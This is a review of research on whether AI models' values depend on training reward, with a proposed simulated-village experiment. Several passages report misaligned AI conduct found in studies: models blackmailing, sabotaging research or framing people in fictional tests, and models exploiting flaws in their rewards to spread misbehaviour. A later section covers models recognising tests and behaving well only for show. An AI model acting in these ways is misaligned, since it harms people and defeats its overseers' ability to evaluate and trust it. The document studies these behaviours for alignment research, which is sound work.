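The models first learned from examples of good answers, and this alone changed their opinions. After one Llama model was trained on real conversations between people and a chatbot, its average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on artificial instructions instead, it became 15 points more supportive of immigration. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to give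 them political views.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Two popular datasets of such pairs changed the models' opinions very little, apparently because the better and worse answers differed mainly in style. So the researchers made their own dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. They marked the supporting answers as better in one condition and the opposing answers as better in the other, using the same prompts and answers in both.

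The effect depended on the training method. With PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the Llama model's support for immigration didn't change when supportive answers earned the higher reward, and fell by only 2 points when opposing answers did. With DPO, which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, support rose by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive. When the preferred answers were opposed, the model moved towards opposition but did not adopt it as its main stance.

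PPO had so little effect partly because developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *p* is the starting probability of an answer, *r* its reward and β the weight of the penalty, training ideally makes the new probability proportional to *p* × e^(*r*/β). Suppose a model initially tells the truth 90% of the time in some situation, and a lie earns 1 more unit of reward than the truth.

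| Weight of the penalty (β) | How often the model tells the truth after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | 88% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 14% |

With a heavy penalty, the model's honesty looks robust to a reward for lying only because the reward had little chance to change it. Bhatia and colleagues confirmed that a lighter penalty allowed larger changes. Their results favour the view that a model's values depend on reward when the reward is strong and clearly distinguishes between opinions, though earlier training still limits how far the model moves. They measured stated opinions on the same topics that the reward covered, so the results don't show whether the models would act on those opinions or apply them to a new subject.

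Changing only the reward is also hard, because the network that scores the answers is usually a language model itself. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten such networks, some built on Google's Gemma models and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and checked which words scored highest. Networks built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom" (*d* of 0.40 to 0.43). The difference remained even when the networks were trained on the same human preferences.

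The two families also differed on the moral foundations that researchers have measured in autistic people. On questions about something good, the Llama networks gave higher scores to words about authority and fairness, and the Gemma networks gave higher scores to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Christian and colleagues traced the contrast between love and freedom to the original models, before any preference training, and found it hard to remove. This is some evidence for robustness, since identical feedback did not make the networks' preferences identical. The result concerns how the networks score words and does not show what a model trained with those scores would do. To make the reward independent of human text, an experimenter would need to write it as a fixed rule.

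### How far the effects of training spread

Rewarding one kind of behaviour sometimes changes behaviour elsewhere. In 2025 Betley and colleagues drew attention to a case where the effect spreads very widely, which they called emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) describes how models trained to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly in situations unrelated to code. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that this can also happen in realistic post-training, when a model learns to exploit flaws in its rewards.

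Both results favour dependence, because a small change in training altered conduct far beyond the situations it covered. The Anthropic study is closer to the question about reward, since the insecure-code study gave a model examples to imitate. Both studies measured conduct, not values directly. A general change in conduct suggests a change in something like values, but if Marks and colleagues are right that post-training selects a character from the many a model has learned to simulate, training a model to write insecure code may instead select a careless or malicious character. The model would then behave badly elsewhere because of how people write about such characters.

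The spread is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the activity inside models as they processed test questions, recorded before any narrow training, partly predicted how badly they would answer each question after that training. They also tried different training schedules, but found no convincing run that learned the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. The starting model, which comes mostly from text, therefore seems to influence where later training has its effects.

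Rewarding good behaviour in some situations can also improve behaviour in others. In the OpenAI study quoted above, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including in subjects the training had not covered, and the improvement persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. This is fairly direct evidence that reward can change behaviour broadly, which favours dependence.

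*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an outside replication, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but found much weaker effects on the other models tested. The GPT-OSS-20B training ran for 100 rounds, each with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough for the other models, or that newer models had less room to improve. How far values depend on reward may therefore vary between learners, even among language models.

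### Training on actions and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting one kind of bad behaviour. In fictional tests where Claude Sonnet 4 could advance its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation only reduced the rate to 15%. When the researchers used answers that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training it fell to about 1%.

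The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations, quite unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on this advice also did better than the others in a broader check for bad behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the test had not improved results on such checks. The advice worked only after another round of revision brought each answer closer to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. Without that revision, the rate was 19%.

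This is relevant to compensatory learning because two models can both learn from examples of perfectly good behaviour and still behave differently in a new situation, if only one of them also learned the reasons for that behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues mostly changed the examples, not the reward, so their comparison doesn't directly favour robustness or dependence. They report that reinforcement learning on the same scenarios had similar effects when the reward matched the desired behaviour.

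The researchers came closer to measuring values by asking models about their beliefs as well as testing their conduct. Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so these models had not just memorised it. But a model's answers differed depending on whether the question asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose blackmail rate was zero. If a person gave one answer about their public role and another about themselves, we would wonder which one reflected their values.

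*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging about such training in general. Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a model that behaves well where developers trained it may not have acquired a value that will guide it elsewhere. Narrow effects are also little evidence that a model's existing values are robust, because a reward that barely affects behaviour outside training doesn't test whether those values would survive a stronger reward.

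### Changing the text instead of the reward

Researchers can also keep the later training fixed and change the text a model is first trained on, which is roughly like raising children with the same innate drives in different cultures. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one. The artificial documents covered scenarios like those in only one of the two sets of questions.

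| Text in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because having learned to recognise bad behaviour made it easier to learn to avoid it.

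This supports Cannell's view that much of what an agent values comes from its culture, and shows that later training doesn't always erase the effect. But a choice between two written options shows at most how a model expects an AI assistant to behave. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, so their margins of error reflect different wordings of the questions, not differences between runs. They also found that the good documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

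The effect of the text was much weaker in a larger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, one on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and one on neither set. All three then learned to reason through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, without any safety training.

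On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions still came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents about AI mostly behaved alike. The version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better on a blackmail test, but the other did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. Tice and colleagues concluded that further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents, which favours dependence. However, small differences in either direction mean little because there was only one run of each version.

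Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects of training on text lasted. Documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the improvement from documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. Values learned from text may therefore last if later rewards support them and fade if the rewards are unrelated to them, much as Byrnes expects of human desires. The two teams also used different documents and models, so this is only one possible explanation.

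### What experiments on language models cannot settle

All these models were trained on a great deal of human writing, so they provide no evidence about minds without human culture, and those cells of the two-by-two table remain empty. Even Tice and colleagues' filtered model was trained on data that excluded most writing about AI but still included novels about guilt and friendship.

The timing also differs, because a language model has already learned what honesty is before post-training begins. Changing its rewards during post-training is therefore more like changing an adult's rewards than like a person being born with different ones. In Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's small networks, damage before training had very different effects from the same damage after training, and the effects of changing rewards might also depend on when the change is made.

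Results from language models may not hold for agents trained mainly by reward. Rewarding a language model for one narrow behaviour may change its behaviour more broadly by selecting a character that the model already knows from text. If so, an agent that has never read about honest people has no honest character for the reward to select. It might learn only the behaviour that earns reward, or it might form broad habits of its own, which experiments on language models would not reveal.

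A model may behave well in a fictional dilemma only because it recognises the dilemma as a test, and OpenAI's researchers warn that reading about AI safety could make models better at recognising tests. This resembles the problem of camouflaging in people, but researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has noticed the test, although these methods are still imperfect.

### A more direct test

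A study designed for the argument from autism would vary social reward from the start, in learners that had read no human text. It could use simple agents in a simulated village, where they gather food, trade, help each other and send messages that may be true or false. At each step an agent's reward would be

*r* = *F* + *w*(*S* + *A*)

where *F* is the food it gains, *S* is the change in its neighbours' wellbeing, and *A* is their approval or disapproval. These last two terms roughly correspond to Byrnes's sympathy reward and approval reward. The experimenters would set the weight *w* at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with 1 as the usual amount. Because the reward for food stays the same, a lower *w* makes social reward weaker relative to other rewards. Later versions could vary sympathy and approval separately.

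Some agents would grow up among established villagers who share food, punish theft and show newcomers what to do. The rest would grow up only with other newcomers. Twenty runs at each of the five weights in each environment would make 200 runs. A comparison of two weights in one environment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 times the standard deviation between runs, and a trend across all five weights would be easier to detect.

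The experimenters would test the agents in situations that never occurred in training, with learning switched off so that the agents couldn't adapt. An agent might find food belonging to a stranger when nobody is watching, or meet a villager too weak to ever return a favour. The experimenters would record how much food the agent gives up to avoid harming or deceiving the stranger or villager. Each explanation predicts a different pattern as *w* falls to zero.

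| | Raised among villagers with norms | Raised without them |
|---|---|---|
| Values are robust | Little change | Little change |
| Values depend on reward | Less concern for others | Less concern for others |
| Culture makes up for weak reward | Little change | Less concern for others |

The researchers could also test the inference from autism. They would add a group of agents with *w* at 0.95, compare it with the group at 1, and use only that comparison to predict how agents at zero would behave. If agents at 0.95 and 1 behaved alike but agents at zero stole whenever they could, the inference would have failed in a case where the right answer is known. Repeating the test in different villages would show how often the inference fails.

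Another group would have the usual rewards but notice only half of their neighbours' reactions. If these agents ended up like those with weak social rewards, researchers studying people could not use final values alone to tell the two causes apart. In a further test, researchers would train agents normally, then set *w* to zero and let them keep learning. Byrnes's account predicts that their concern for others would fade, and the experiment would show how fast.

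Simulated villagers would have nothing as rich as a human idea of honesty, and their norms would be simpler than those of children in a playground. The experimenters would also decide what counts as a neighbour's wellbeing, which may make concern for others easier to learn than it is in life. A version with language models would be more realistic but take much more computing. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip to pretrain each model. Pretraining five models on each of two kinds of text would take about 200,000 hours, after which the researchers could copy each model and give the copies different amounts of reward for approval. They could weaken human culture in one kind of text by removing discussions of right and wrong, but they couldn't remove it entirely, because even recipes and bus timetables depend on people generally doing what they say they will.
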